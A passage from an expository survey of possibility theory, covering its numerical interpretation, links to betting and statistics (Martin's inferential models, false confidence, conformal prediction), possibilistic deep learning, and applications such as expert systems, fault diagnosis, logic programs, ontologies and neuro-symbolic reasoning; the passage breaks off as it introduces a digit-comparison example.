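In the last row, the library is more probable than the office, although it is less possible. A reasoner who accepts every proposition with a certainty above 0 would accept that she is in her office, even though its probability may be only 0.3 on the numerical reading. A certainty above 0 is enough for acceptance in the ordinal sense, but a probability above 1/2 is guaranteed only if the certainty is also above 1/2. Changing the levels can also change the probability bounds, even if the order of the places stays the same. If the library's level rises from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, the set now includes distributions that give the office only 0.2.

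The numerical reading also fixes the problem in the example of the machine with a thousand parts. If "some part fails" had the same possibility as a single failure, 0.001, the bound would be false, because the probability that some part fails is 63%. The levels have to bound the probability of every proposition, including long disjunctions, so at least one state with a failure must have a level of 0.63 or more. This accounts for the way small chances add up, but it makes the bounds on individual failures very loose.

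### Where the numbers come from

Confidence intervals are the most natural source. Suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a repair will take 4 to 6 days, 90% sure that it will take 3 to 8, and certain that it will take 2 to 12. The intervals are nested, and each confidence level is a lower bound on a probability. The possibility of a duration is 1 minus the highest confidence of any interval that excludes it:

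| Duration in days | Intervals that exclude it | Possibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 6 | none | 1 |
| 3 to 4, or 6 to 8 | the 50% interval | 0.5 |
| 2 to 3, or 8 to 12 | the 50% and 90% intervals | 0.1 |
| anything else | all three | 0 |

This is the rule that possibilistic logic uses to turn more or less certain statements into a ranking, applied to numbers. The probability that a repair takes more than 8 days is therefore at most 0.1. With an interval for every confidence level, the steps become a smooth curve. In *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001) count it as an advantage that the curve contains all the intervals at once, so nobody has to choose the conventional 95% beforehand.

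The engineer can give even less information than this, just a range of 2 to 12 days and a most likely value of 5 days. The possibility distribution that rises in a straight line from 0 at 2 days to 1 at 5 days, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 12 days, bounds every single-peaked probability distribution with that range and peak. The probability that a repair takes more than 10 days is then at most 2/7.

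There are two standard ways to convert a probability distribution into possibility degrees. The first gives each state the total probability of that state and all less probable ones. When the probabilities are all different, these are the tightest bounds that preserve their order. The second gives state s the sum of min(p(s), p(t)) over all states t.

| | Office | Library | Home | Abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
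| Probability | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Tightest bounds | 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cautious conversion | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

Dividing every probability by the highest does not always give upper bounds on probability. With probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the last two states each get possibility 1/3, so their disjunction also has possibility 1/3, but its probability is 0.4. Dubois, Prade and Smets recommend the tightest bounds for frequencies, because replacing a well-established distribution by bounds already loses information. They recommend the cautious conversion for a person's betting odds, for a reason related to the usual argument for probability.

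### Must degrees of belief be probabilities?

Frank Ramsey and de Finetti identified a degree of belief in A with the price at which a person would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. If the prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can choose a set of tickets on which the person loses whatever happens. Suppose someone uses possibility degrees as prices and values the ticket for "in her office" at 1 and the ticket for "not in her office" at 0.7. This person will buy both tickets for 1.70 and receive 1 from whichever one pays out, so they lose 0.70. Using certainty degrees as prices also guarantees a loss, because someone who prices the tickets at 0.3 and 0 will sell both for 0.30 and then have to pay out 1.

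Martin (2025), in a review of statistical methods built on possibility theory, points out that this works only if the person is willing to buy and sell each ticket at the same price. Someone who knows which die is about to roll can set one price for "six", but someone who knows only that it comes from a bag of differently loaded dice has good reason to set a buying price based on the lowest probability of a six and a selling price based on the highest.

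Using two prices protects a person from a guaranteed loss. They buy a ticket on A for N(A) or less and sell one for Π(A) or more. Buying both of the tickets above costs at most 0.30, and selling both brings in at least 1.70. The same protection holds for any combination of bets. Let P be any probability in the set that π represents. Each ticket the person buys costs no more than its average payoff under P, and each ticket they sell brings in at least that much. Their average gain under P therefore cannot be negative, as it would be if the bets lost in every state. The proof needs only one such P, which normalisation guarantees. The mathematician Robin Giles proposed this reading of possibility degrees in 1982.

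However, avoiding sure loss shows only that the prices are consistent, not that they are useful. This person refuses every bet on "in her office" at prices between 0.3 and 1, and someone in total ignorance refuses all bets at any price strictly between 0 and 1.

Dubois and his co-authors reply differently. They accept that a person who has to bet will use one set of odds, but many states of belief lead to the same odds, as with the tested and the untested coin. Within Shafer's theory of belief functions, they prove that the least committed of these states is always a possibility distribution, the same one that the cautious conversion gives. For odds of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it gives the library a possibility of 0.65. This reply also depends on an assumption about how beliefs turn into odds, namely that when the person bets, a weight supporting a set of states as a whole is split equally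 among them.

The physicist R. T. Cox argued without bets in 1946. His theorem starts from these assumptions:

1. The plausibility of a proposition, given some information, is a single real number.
2. The plausibility of A fixes that of "not A".
3. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A, and it rises smoothly and strictly with each.

The plausibility of "A and B and C" must come out the same when it is worked out in two different orders. Together with the third assumption, this implies that the rule for "and" is multiplication, once the numbers are suitably rescaled. The second assumption then implies that the rescaled numbers for A and "not A" sum to 1. The proof also needs a rich enough set of propositions, as Joseph Halpern showed in 1999 by constructing a finite counterexample.

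Possibility degrees violate the second assumption, because "in her office" and "not abroad" both have possibility 1 but their negations have 0.7 and 0.1. The product-based version of the theory satisfies the third assumption, but the min-based version does not, because a minimum doesn't always rise when one of its terms does. Possibilists reply by rejecting the first assumption, that a single number can represent a degree of belief. If the pair of N(A) and Π(A) represents it instead, the pair for A does determine the pair for "not A". For example, 0.3 and 1 for "in her office" become 0 and 0.7 for "not in her office". Cox's proof doesn't show that one number is enough, so anyone who doubts this can consistently reject its conclusion.

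Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian statistician, offered a third argument in 1982. A person attaches a number to each of several events and later pays a penalty for each, depending on the number and on whether the event happened. The penalties add up. Lindley showed that, under mild conditions on the penalty, the numbers must be probabilities or a fixed transformation of them, since otherwise some other set of numbers is certain to cost less. Take the squared error as the penalty and report three different pairs of numbers for "in her office" and "not in her office":

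| Numbers reported | Penalty if she is in her office | Penalty if she is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| possibility degrees: 1 and 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| certainty degrees: 0.3 and 0 | 0.49 | 1.09 |
| probabilities: 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The probabilities give a smaller loss in both cases. Like Cox's argument, this one depends on the premise that the person reports one number per event, and the same reply applies. But it does have some force against a possibilist who has to give a single number, as in a weather forecast. That person should report a probability from inside the interval rather than either end of it.

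None of these replies defends the purely ordinal theory. Buying and selling prices are sums of money, so they require numerical levels. Any numerical labelling of the colleague's ranking would protect the person from sure loss, but each labelling leads to different prices, and the ranking contains no information about which to use. The ordinal theory escapes the three arguments because they all start from a numerical degree of belief, which the theory doesn't provide. Dubois, Prade and Smets mention the ordinal approach as one way to avoid the problem of measuring degrees of belief. However, an ordinal reasoner cannot say what odds to accept.

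### Possibility distributions from data

Statistics has become the most developed use of numerical possibility degrees. A statistician observes data z, assumes that they come from a family of distributions with an unknown parameter θ, and wants to know what the data say about θ without assuming any probabilities for it beforehand. An *inferential model* turns the data into lower and upper probabilities for every hypothesis about θ. In Martin's version these are certainty and possibility degrees, and the construction has two steps:

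1. Rank the values of θ by *relative likelihood*, R(z, θ), which is the probability (or probability density) of the data if θ is the true value, divided by the highest such figure for any value.
2. Give each θ the level π(θ) = the probability, if θ is the true value, of getting data Z with R(Z, θ) ≤ R(z, θ).

The second step is to calculate how often data would fit θ as badly as the actual data do, or worse. Martin calls the resulting curve the *contour*. The value of θ that fits the data best has level 1, so the contour is normalised, and hypotheses get their degrees of possibility and necessity from it in the usual way.

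Suppose someone measures an unknown quantity θ once, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, and observes 1.96. A candidate value of θ fits the data worse the further it lies from 1.96. Its level is the probability of an error at least as large as that distance.

| Value of θ | Relative likelihood | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
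| 2.96 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 3.92 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The value 0 gets level 0.05, because an error of 1.96 or more in either direction happens 5% of the time. "θ is at most 0" therefore has possibility 0.05, and "θ is above 0" has certainty 0.95. "θ is between 1 and 3" has possibility 1 and certainty 0.66. A Bayesian who starts with an even spread over all values of θ gives it a probability of 0.68, and the resulting distribution belongs to the set that the contour represents.

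The numbers earn their meaning from a condition that Martin calls *strong validity*. For every θ and every α,

the probability, if θ is the true value, that π(θ) ≤ α is at most α.

In other words, the true value gets a level of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and a level of 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. This follows from the second step of the construction, which gives θ a level of α or less only when the data are among the worst-fitting for θ, and these have a total probability of at most α. For the single measurement, the values with a level of at least 0.05 run from 0 to 3.92, which is the textbook 95% confidence interval.

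The guarantee also covers hypotheses. A false hypothesis leaves out the true value, so its certainty is at most 1 minus the level of the true value. That level is 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time, so a false hypothesis reaches a certainty of 0.95 at most 5% of the time, even if someone chooses it after looking at the data.

An ordinal scale could not provide any of this. Replacing each level with its square root preserves the order of the values, but it raises the level of the value 0 to 0.22, and the values with levels of at least 0.05 then form a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one. The relative likelihoods in the table rank the values in the same order as the contour, but Martin notes that they offer no comparable control over errors.

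When a model has several unknowns, the statistician can get the contour for one of them by taking the maximum over the others, just as the possibility of any proposition is a maximum. This preserves validity but is often too cautious. Alternatively, the statistician can take the maximum of the relative likelihood in step 1, before computing any levels. Martin illustrates both methods with Charles Darwin's fifteen comparisons of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants, where both the average difference in height and its variability are unknown. The second method reproduces Student's t-test and gives a difference of zero a level of about 0.05. The first gives a noticeably wider curve. Even the second method becomes inefficient when there are very many other unknowns.

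Lin (2025), in *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, applies the theory to a common mistake in data analysis, selecting the variables that seem to matter and then computing confidence intervals from the same data as if those variables had been chosen in advance. Lin splits the data at random, selects variables on one part and computes contours on the other. The resulting intervals are the ordinary t-intervals. Because results may depend on the split, Lin also repeats the procedure with several splits and gives each value the highest level it reaches in any of them. This can only raise the level of the true value, so low levels don't become more frequent and the guarantee still holds, but the intervals are wider.

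Many of these intervals already exist in textbooks. Martin proves that any family of nested confidence intervals, and any test with nested rejection regions, corresponds to a valid contour, and he counts this in the theory's favor. Statisticians have long told students that a confidence interval is not a probability statement about θ, without saying what it is instead. Martin reads it as the set of values that are still sufficiently plausible. The theory adds this interpretation and lets one curve cover a wider range of hypotheses, but it does not give a better interval for the single measurement.

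### False confidence

Martin's case against using an ordinary probability distribution for θ rests on a theorem that Balch, Martin and Ferson proved in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017). The theorem covers any method, Bayesian or not, that turns data into a probability distribution with a density over θ. For any probability threshold and any error rate below 100%, there is a false hypothesis whose probability under the method reaches the threshold more often than that error rate.

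The proof uses a tiny neighbourhood of the true value. Suppose θ is 0, so the hypothesis that θ is more than 0.01 away from 0 is false. With one measurement and a flat prior, the Bayesian posterior is a normal curve centred on the measurement with standard deviation 1, which puts at most 0.008 of its probability on any interval of width 0.02. The false hypothesis therefore gets a probability above 0.99 whatever the measurement is. Under the possibilistic model, it reaches a certainty of 0.95 only if the measurement is more than 1.97 away from 0, which happens just under 5% of the time.

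Satellite collision warnings show why this might matter. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, two objects collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other. If the best estimate is a direct hit with a standard error of 10 metres, the probability of collision is 68%. The same estimate with a standard error of one kilometre gives 0.8%, so worse tracking makes the satellite look safer. In the possibilistic model, the certainty of a collision also falls, from 0.68 to 0.008, but its possibility is 1 in both cases, which shows the operator that poor data have not excluded a collision. However, when data are poor, many harmless encounters will also have a possibility of 1, and the operator has to decide what to do about them on other grounds.

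False confidence can also affect ordinary hypotheses. Martin shows this in reply to a possible Bayesian objection that nobody cares about hypotheses such as "θ is not within 0.01 of 0", whose high probability simply reflects the size of the set. In his example, a straight line has intercept 0.3 and slope 0.1, so it crosses zero at −3, and the false hypothesis is that it crosses above −1. He simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points each and computed the Bayesian distribution with a standard default prior. The false hypothesis frequently got a high probability, whatever threshold he chose for "high". The crossing point is a ratio of two unknowns, and Martin currently conjectures that false confidence tends to affect hypotheses about such non-linear functions of the unknowns. Nobody has yet characterised the affected hypotheses exactly.

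*False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) acknowledges that the existence of affected hypotheses may not be a serious concern in itself, but argues that giving up additivity is the only sure protection as long as nobody can identify those hypotheses. According to *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), the problem disappears when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. If θ varies from case to case in a known way, a small set of values is unlikely to contain it. The theorem is therefore an objection to default priors, which stand in for missing knowledge, but not to Bayesian reasoning from genuine prior information.

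Martin's model has its own gap in its treatment of bets. For any fixed data, its buying and selling prices avoid sure loss, but it does not obtain them by conditioning earlier prices. It could not, because the standard rule for updating sets of probabilities leaves total ignorance unchanged, so someone who starts with no information would never learn anything. Bets made partly before and partly after the data arrive raise further questions of consistency, which his review does not address.

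### What the guarantee costs

Validity alone is easy to achieve, since a contour that gives every value level 1 for any data is valid, though useless. Martin reports a theorem by himself and Williams showing that, as the sample grows and under the usual regularity conditions, the likelihood-based contour approaches the one for a normal distribution with the smallest variance that classical theory allows. With enough data, validity therefore involves no loss of precision.

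Two papers from 2026 give a measure of efficiency for small samples. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) starts with a penalty, such as distance from the true value. For each level α, it finds the worst penalty among the values whose possibility is at least α. The risk is the average of these worst penalties over all levels and over repeated data. If the penalty is instead the size of the set of values, the risk is the expected area under the contour, which equals the expected length of the confidence interval averaged over all confidence levels. For the single normal measurement, this area is 1.60. Raner proved that, for penalties based on distance from the true value, no valid contour has a lower maximum risk than the one in the table above.

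The second paper, Raner (2026), in *Efficient inferential models and their fiducial connections*, shows that a poor choice of contour can be expensive. Its example has five independent waiting times from an exponential distribution with unknown mean θ. Let x be their total and u = x/θ. Three reasonable contours rank the values of θ by three similar formulas and then convert the ranking into levels in the same way as before:

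| Source of the ranking | Rank θ by | Most possible θ if x = 10 | Expected area under the contour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| density of the random variable u | u⁴e⁻ᵘ | 2.5 | about 60% above the best |
| likelihood | u⁵e⁻ᵘ | 2 | 8.7% above the best |
| smallest area | u⁶e⁻ᵘ | 1.67 | the best |

All three have exactly the stated error rate at every level, so they are equally valid, but the first produces much longer intervals on average. Martin's construction uses the likelihood, which does almost as well as the best.

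The order of the three depends on how one measures length. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 2 to 4, Raner's formula for the best contour gives u⁵e⁻ᵘ, and the likelihood contour comes first. Raner accepts this dependence and treats a change of scale as a change in the question. In other models the best ranking can also depend on the data, in which case it may be invalid and need repair. For a measurement with both additive and proportional error, one valid repair had a smaller area than the original, which was optimal only within a narrower class of contours.

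### Machine learning

Martin links his construction to machine learning by applying it to the next observation instead of a parameter. The method starts with n past observations and a rule for how odd any one of them looks beside the rest. The level of a candidate for the next observation is the share of the n + 1 values, including the candidate, that look at least as odd as it does. After 19 observations, a candidate odder than all of them gets level 1/20, or 0.05. This is *conformal prediction*, a popular way to attach guaranteed error rates to a learning algorithm. It requires only that the order of the observations carries no information.

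Neural networks pose a harder problem, because they often give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data. A network that classifies images gives each class a probability, but the probability does not show how much evidence supports it. The Bayesian remedy averages over all the settings of the network's weights that fit the data, but this takes too much computation for large networks. Less demanding methods train a single network to output a distribution over predictions, but critics say their training objectives have no clear justification.

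*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average over a network's weights with a maximum. Each setting of the weights gets a possibility level that falls exponentially with its error on the training data, with the best setting at 1. A prediction for a given input then gets the level of the most possible weights that produce it. If the input is a training example, a large enough network can fit all the other examples whatever it predicts for this one. Under the usual training loss, the prediction's level is then the probability it gives the correct label. For example, a prediction that gives the correct label probability 0.7 has level 0.7.

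The network learns to approximate these levels with a formula that needs one number αₖ for each class. Let m be the prediction in which each class has its share of the total evidence. The level of any other prediction p is then the product over the classes of (pₖ/mₖ) raised to the power αₖ. Take two classes and a best prediction of 75% to 25%:

| Evidence for the two classes | Best prediction | Level of a 50–50 prediction |
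| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 | 75% to 25% | 0.59 |
| 30 and 10 | 75% to 25% | 0.005 |

An ordinary classifier would output 75% in both cases, but here the first network assigns an even chance a high possibility and the second assigns it almost none. With no evidence, every prediction has level 1, which represents total ignorance. Adapting an existing program means replacing the standard loss function with about ten lines of code.

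Ni and colleagues tested the method on standard image classification, data sets where some classes have few examples, distinctions between very similar classes, detection of inputs unlike the training data, and large language models. They report results that match or improve on those of the leading methods that need less computation, which also output a distribution over predictions directly. However, the levels do not have the meaning they have in Martin's models. With total ignorance at the start and the usual loss, the levels of the weights are relative likelihoods, and the method omits the second step, which turns relative likelihoods into error rates. A prediction at level 0.05 is less plausible than one at 0.5, but there is no guarantee that the truth has a level of 0.05 or lower at most 5% of the time.

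*Probabilistic Classification from Possibilistic Data* (Baaj and Marquis, 2026) uses possibility degrees as training labels. For example, when annotators disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, their judgements may amount to possibility 1 for "follows", 0.6 for "neither" and 0.2 for "contradicts". Treated as bounds, these degrees require the network to give "follows" a probability of at least 0.4 and "contradicts" at most 0.2. Baaj and Marquis also require a more possible label to be more probable, because the bounds alone allow the opposite order, as they did for the colleague's library and office.

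If the network's output satisfies all the conditions, the loss is zero. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the nearest probability distribution that satisfies them and trains the network towards it. The natural baseline is to train towards one fixed distribution, such as 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, derived from the levels by running the cautious conversion backwards. In an experiment on artificial data, training towards the nearest admissible distribution could improve predictions over this fixed target. Baaj and Marquis also tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with a hundred human judgements each, and found the computation fast enough for practical use.

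## Where the ordinal theory has been used

Statistics and deep learning need possibility levels whose numerical values matter. Most other uses of the theory need only an order, usually because the people who supply the information can say which of two statements they trust more but not by how much. Researchers have tested some of these uses much more thoroughly than others.

### Expert systems and fault diagnosis

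MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, diagnosed meningitis and blood infections. A full probabilistic calculation would have needed the probability of each combination of findings for each disease, which no specialist could supply. MYCIN's designers instead attached a certainty factor to each rule. The program multiplied factors along a chain of rules and combined the factors of rules that supported the same diagnosis, so two factors of 0.6 gave 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. Combining factors this way makes sense only if the rules rest on separate evidence, which the factors don't indicate. Even so, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*, they became the standard approach in rule-based systems.

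Possibilistic logic began as an alternative for the same kind of program. Dubois and Prade trace it to the inference engines of expert systems and cite work by Farreny and others from 1986. In this form, each rule "if p then q" has two levels. The level r is the possibility that q is false when p is true, and s is the possibility that q is true when p is false. If both are below 1, then

Π(q) = max(Π(p), min(s, Π(not p)))

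Π(not q) = max(min(r, Π(p)), Π(not p)).

These formulas have the same form as the law of total probability, with the maximum in place of the sum and the minimum in place of the product. Take the rule "if the culture is positive, the infection is bacterial", with r = 0.2 and s = 0.5:

| What the doctor knows about the culture | Π(bacterial) | Π(not bacterial) | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
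| almost surely positive (negative has possibility 0.3) | 1 | 0.3 | bacterial, with certainty 0.7 |
| negative | 0.5 | 1 | not bacterial, with certainty 0.5 |
| nobody has done one | 1 | 1 | none |

The calculation needs no prior probability of a bacterial infection, and a missing test correctly leaves the doctor ignorant. When two rules, each with certainty 0.6, support the same diagnosis, the diagnosis also gets 0.6, whereas MYCIN's certainty factors gave 0.84.

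CADIAG-2 is another medical expert system, a well-known one with weighted rules. Ciabattoni, Picado Muiño and colleagues modelled it separately with fuzzy logic, probability theory and possibilistic logic. They note that such systems have no established formal framework. The rules themselves therefore do little to determine the calculus, and a weight that a specialist assigned decades ago can be interpreted in at least three ways.

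Fault diagnosis in satellites has a similar shortage of numbers. Engineers know what each fault would do, but few satellites of one design fly, so there are seldom enough failures to count. *Practical Model-Based Diagnosis with Qualitative Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2013) draws on work from 1994 by Cayrac, Dubois, Haziza and Prade, who brought possibility theory into the analysis of satellite faults and their effects. The basic calculation follows from possibilistic logic. If a fault would produce an effect with certainty α, and the effect is absent, then the possibility of the fault is at most 1 − α. The most certain expectation that fails sets the limit. In an invented example, the voltage has dropped but the temperature is normal:

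| Fault | Voltage drops | Temperature | Possibility of the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| battery | certain to 0.9 | rises, certain to 0.4 | 0.6 |
| voltage sensor | certain to 0.7 | stays normal, certain to 0.8 | 1 |

The engineer would check the sensor first. Had the temperature risen, the battery would have had possibility 1 and the sensor 0.2.

Bigham (2013), in *Exploiting Uncertain and Temporal Information in Correlation*, describes a modelling language for diagnosis in telecommunications and uses a satellite subsystem as the example. The language is meant for systems whose functional model is incomplete and whose timing is known only roughly. Possibilistic logic and probability theory, as Bigham's applications use it, both meet the language's requirements, so the language gives no reason to prefer either.

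Outside this line of work, Bayesian networks largely replaced certainty factors. They reduce the number of probabilities a specialist has to supply by specifying which findings are independent of each other, and hospital records, where they exist, can supply the rest. Dubois and Prade's survey mentions no trial comparing possibilistic diagnosis with a Bayesian network.

### Logic programs with certainty levels

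Logic programs can also use levels to set the merits of different courses of action side by side. *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models* uses an example about a pregnant patient who is vomiting. Experts have supplied these rules:

- Medicine A relieves vomiting (0.7), and medicine B relieves it (0.6).
- In pregnancy, medicine A causes malnutrition (0.7), and medicine B causes it (0.1).
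- A vomiting patient who is not taking A gets B (1).

As the program stands, it has one solution, in which the patient takes B. Suppose the doctors also regard A as an acceptable treatment. The program then lacks a rule, and the learning task is to find it from examples of solutions that the program should have and solutions that it should not. The missing rule is "a vomiting patient who is not taking B gets A", with certainty 1. The program then has two solutions:

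| | Relief | Malnutrition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| medicine A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| medicine B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The paper says that neither solution follows before the new rule is added, but the second one does follow from the rules as given.

For each wanted solution, the learning method collects the sets of rules that would support every fact in it at exactly the right level, without circular support. It discards any rule that would spoil another wanted solution. It then combines the sets, adds rules to block unwanted solutions if necessary, and keeps the smallest program that fits. Its running time is at most doubly exponential in the size of the task. On the medical example, it finds the single missing rule, while a quicker method from the same paper returns ten rules.

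The researchers tested an implementation on 440 randomly generated tasks and compared it with ILASP4, a leading system for learning answer set programs:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Solved by the new method | Solved by ILASP4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the medical example | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a gene network of the plant *Arabidopsis* | 100 | 100 | 5 |
| a gene network of the T-cell receptor | 240 | 240 | 0 |

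The new method usually took a small fraction of a second. The implementation handles only programs without certainty levels, because nobody has yet built an efficient solver for programs that have them. ILASP4 was also designed for a more general problem, in which examples may be incomplete and rules may contain variables. The result is encouraging for learning ordinary programs, but it does not show whether the levels are useful.

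It is also unclear whether an ordinal scale suits the example. Clinical trials measure facts like "Medicine A relieves vomiting in 70% of cases", and a doctor with trial results would want to use them as probabilities. The ordinal levels are appropriate if the experts meant only that A is a surer remedy than B.

### Learning from what people find typical

Rules without numbers can also come from crowds of untrained people, most of whom cannot write logic but can say what one would typically do in a given situation. Their answers contradict each other, but the standard methods for default rules require consistent input. In 2016, Kuželka and colleagues proposed a way to learn a consistent possibilistic theory from such answers.

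The researchers described 3,706 situations in American football to workers on an online platform, including details such as the field position, time left and score, and asked for the most appropriate play. They did the same with 2,388 situations in Texas hold'em poker, where the choices were to fold, call or raise. Five people judged each situation. Every answer became a default rule, and the researchers made false rules by replacing the recommended action with another.

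The program starts with an empty theory. In each cycle, it picks some rules that the current theory gets wrong, shortens them at random into candidate formulas, and tries each candidate at every certainty level. It then adds the best one, deletes formulas that have become unnecessary, and looks for better levels for the rest. The search is heuristic because even deciding whether some ordering of given formulas fits all the examples is harder than ordinary satisfiability (it is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy).

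A theoretical result supports keeping the number of levels small. The *VC dimension* of a class of theories is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and classes with a higher dimension need more data. For theories that place n given formulas on at most k levels, the dimension is at most n log₂ k. With a hundred formulas and four levels, it is at most 200, and doubling the number of levels raises this bound to 300.

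The theory it learned about poker is easy to read. The lowest level contains the default "call". A rule above it is to raise with three of a kind. An exception at a higher level is to call with three of a kind when there are three hearts on the board and the opponent raised on the last card. When a player has three of a kind, the contradiction between "call" and "raise" drowns the lowest level, and "raise" remains. The lowest level also contains a formula stating that a certain combination of cards doesn't occur. When it does occur, the formula is false, so the whole level drowns, including "call", and the theory gives no default advice.

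The researchers tested the theories on answers from people whose rules had not been used in learning, and compared them with three standard classifiers. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Method | Poker | Football |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | 41.1 | 74.6 |
| Possibilistic theory | 40.5 | 68.3 |
| Rule learner (RIPPER) | 39.9 | 73.1 |
| Random forest | 38.6 | 72.4 |

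On poker the four methods were nearly equal, and all did badly, probably because the answers were of mixed quality. On football the possibilistic theory came last. It has the advantage of being compact: the total length of its poker rules is less than a tenth of the number of nodes in the decision tree. It can also learn from rules in which the conclusion of one is the condition of another. On such rules, the classifiers' predictions may contradict each other. The crowdsourced rules did not have this form, so the experiment could not measure how much this advantage matters.

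### Making a probabilistic model readable

The weights in Markov logic usually come from data, but they are hard to interpret because the effect of each weight depends on all the other formulas. For example, if "birds fly" has weight 10 and "Antarctic birds do not fly" has weight 5, the model predicts that an Antarctic bird flies, because breaking the first rule lowers the probability more than breaking the second.

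*Encoding Markov Logic Networks in Possibilistic Logic* (Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, 2015) gives an exact translation of Markov logic networks for one common use, which is to find the most probable states that fit the evidence and conclude whatever is true in all of them. These conclusions depend only on how the states are ordered by probability, so a possibilistic base can give the same ones. The translation joins the formulas in each set with "or" and gives the result a certainty level according to the lowest penalty a state can incur while breaking all of them.

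One of their examples, with birds in place of its letters, has three formulas: birds have legs (5), birds fly (5), and birds that are penguins do not fly (10). The translation produces five:

| Formula | Lowest penalty for breaking it |
| --- | --- |
| if it is a bird, it has legs | 5 |
| if it is a bird, it flies | 5 |
| if it is a bird and a penguin, it does not fly | 10 |
| if it is a bird, it has legs or flies | 10 |
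| if it is a bird and a penguin, it has legs or does not fly | 15 |

For a penguin, the state with the lowest penalty breaks "birds fly" and has a penalty of 5, so the first two formulas drown. The third implies that the penguin does not fly, and the fourth then implies that it has legs. Possibilistic logic cannot reach this conclusion from the original three formulas alone, but adding the "or" formulas makes the list longer. Twenty formulas may have over a million combinations, so the researchers add only the "or" formulas needed for certain kinds of evidence, such as at most four known facts.

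The translation can expose mistakes in the rules. In another example, the rules and their weights are that birds fly (10), Antarctic animals do not (1), heavy things do not (10) and things with jet packs do (100). They are intended to mean that heavy Antarctic birds do not fly unless they have a jet pack. The translated theory shows that the model does not settle whether a heavy bird from elsewhere flies, because the two weights of 10 cancel out. These examples are illustrations, and the paper reports no experiment on whether people find the translated theories easier to understand.

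The translation also loses the probabilities, and even the most probable state may have a probability below one half. Judging how far to trust a prediction therefore requires the original model.

Because the exact translation can be so long, Kuželka and colleagues also tried learning an approximate one. They asked Markov models of four standard data sets which conclusions followed from up to five known facts, and trained on 1,000 answers for each. The percentages below show how often each method agreed with the probabilistic model on 1,000 further questions:

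| Data set (number of variables) | Possibilistic theory | Random forest | Decision tree | Rule learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NLTCS (16) | 78.1 | 69.6 | 70.2 | 67.7 |
| MSNBC (17) | 62.0 | 61.9 | 62.0 | 48.8 |
| Plants (69) | 73.1 | 77.8 | 71.4 | 53.8 |
| DNA (180) | 52.8 | 56.6 | 54.9 | 51.1 |

The possibilistic theories did about as well as the forests and trees, with roughly half as many literals as the trees. But their agreement with the models they are supposed to explain was 78% at best and 53% on the largest model, which is too low for them to replace those models.

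### Contradictory ontologies and uncertain records

In computing, an *ontology* is a shared vocabulary with general statements about its terms, such as "no student is a member of the permanent staff". Records from several sources that use the same ontology often contradict it. A university may know that its payroll is more reliable than an old web page without knowing how often either is wrong, so it can rank the records by reliability but not assign them probabilities.

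Suppose the payroll lists Ann as permanent staff (0.8), and the web page lists Ann and Bob as students (0.5 each). If the general statement that permanent staff are not students has level 1, the inconsistency level is 0.5. The possibilistic repair keeps only the records above that level, so it keeps Ann's staff record and drops both student records, even though nothing contradicts Bob's. This is the drowning effect again, and other repairs for ranked records try to keep more of them. *Recursive algorithms to repair prioritized and inconsistent dl-lite knowledge base* (2019) belongs to this line of work.

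The possibilistic repair is attractive because it takes little computation. Dubois and Prade report that adding certainty levels to DL-Lite, a family of ontology languages designed for fast reasoning, does not increase the computation that reasoning requires. If the sources are only partly comparable, for example because nobody can say whether the payroll or the library register is better, a method that Belabbes and Benferhat published in 2022 still finds a single repair in a reasonable time.

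Databases with uncertain records use the levels in much the same way. For example, a database might contain the records that Ann teaches logic (0.9) and that logic meets in the north building (0.6). Together they support the conclusion that Ann teaches in the north building at 0.6, the lower of the two levels. If two records about another course support the same conclusion at 0.7, its level rises to 0.7. Computing a probability instead would require information about whether the records are independent. Even if they are, computing exact probabilities for some simple queries is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the states that make a formula true.

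Levels can also guide database design. Link and Prade proposed in 2019 that rows may be more or less possible and that the rules they should obey may be more or less certain. If each employee should have one office, and the only row that breaks this rule has possibility 0.3, the rule has certainty 0.7. The arguments for using possibility theory in both ontologies and databases concern the amount of computation needed and the kind of information available. The survey cites no test of whether its answers are correct more often than a probabilistic system's.

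### Neural networks joined to possibilistic rules

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network that recognises things with explicit rules for reasoning about them. Nearly all of them use probabilities. In DeepProbLog, for example, the network outputs the probabilities of facts, and exact inference is #P-hard. *Π-NeSy* (Baaj and Marquis, 2025) replaces the probabilistic reasoning with possibilistic rules, mainly because these take less computation and can themselves be uncertain, whereas DeepProbLog treats its rules as certain.

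Their running example is to decide whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, are the same. It takes four steps:

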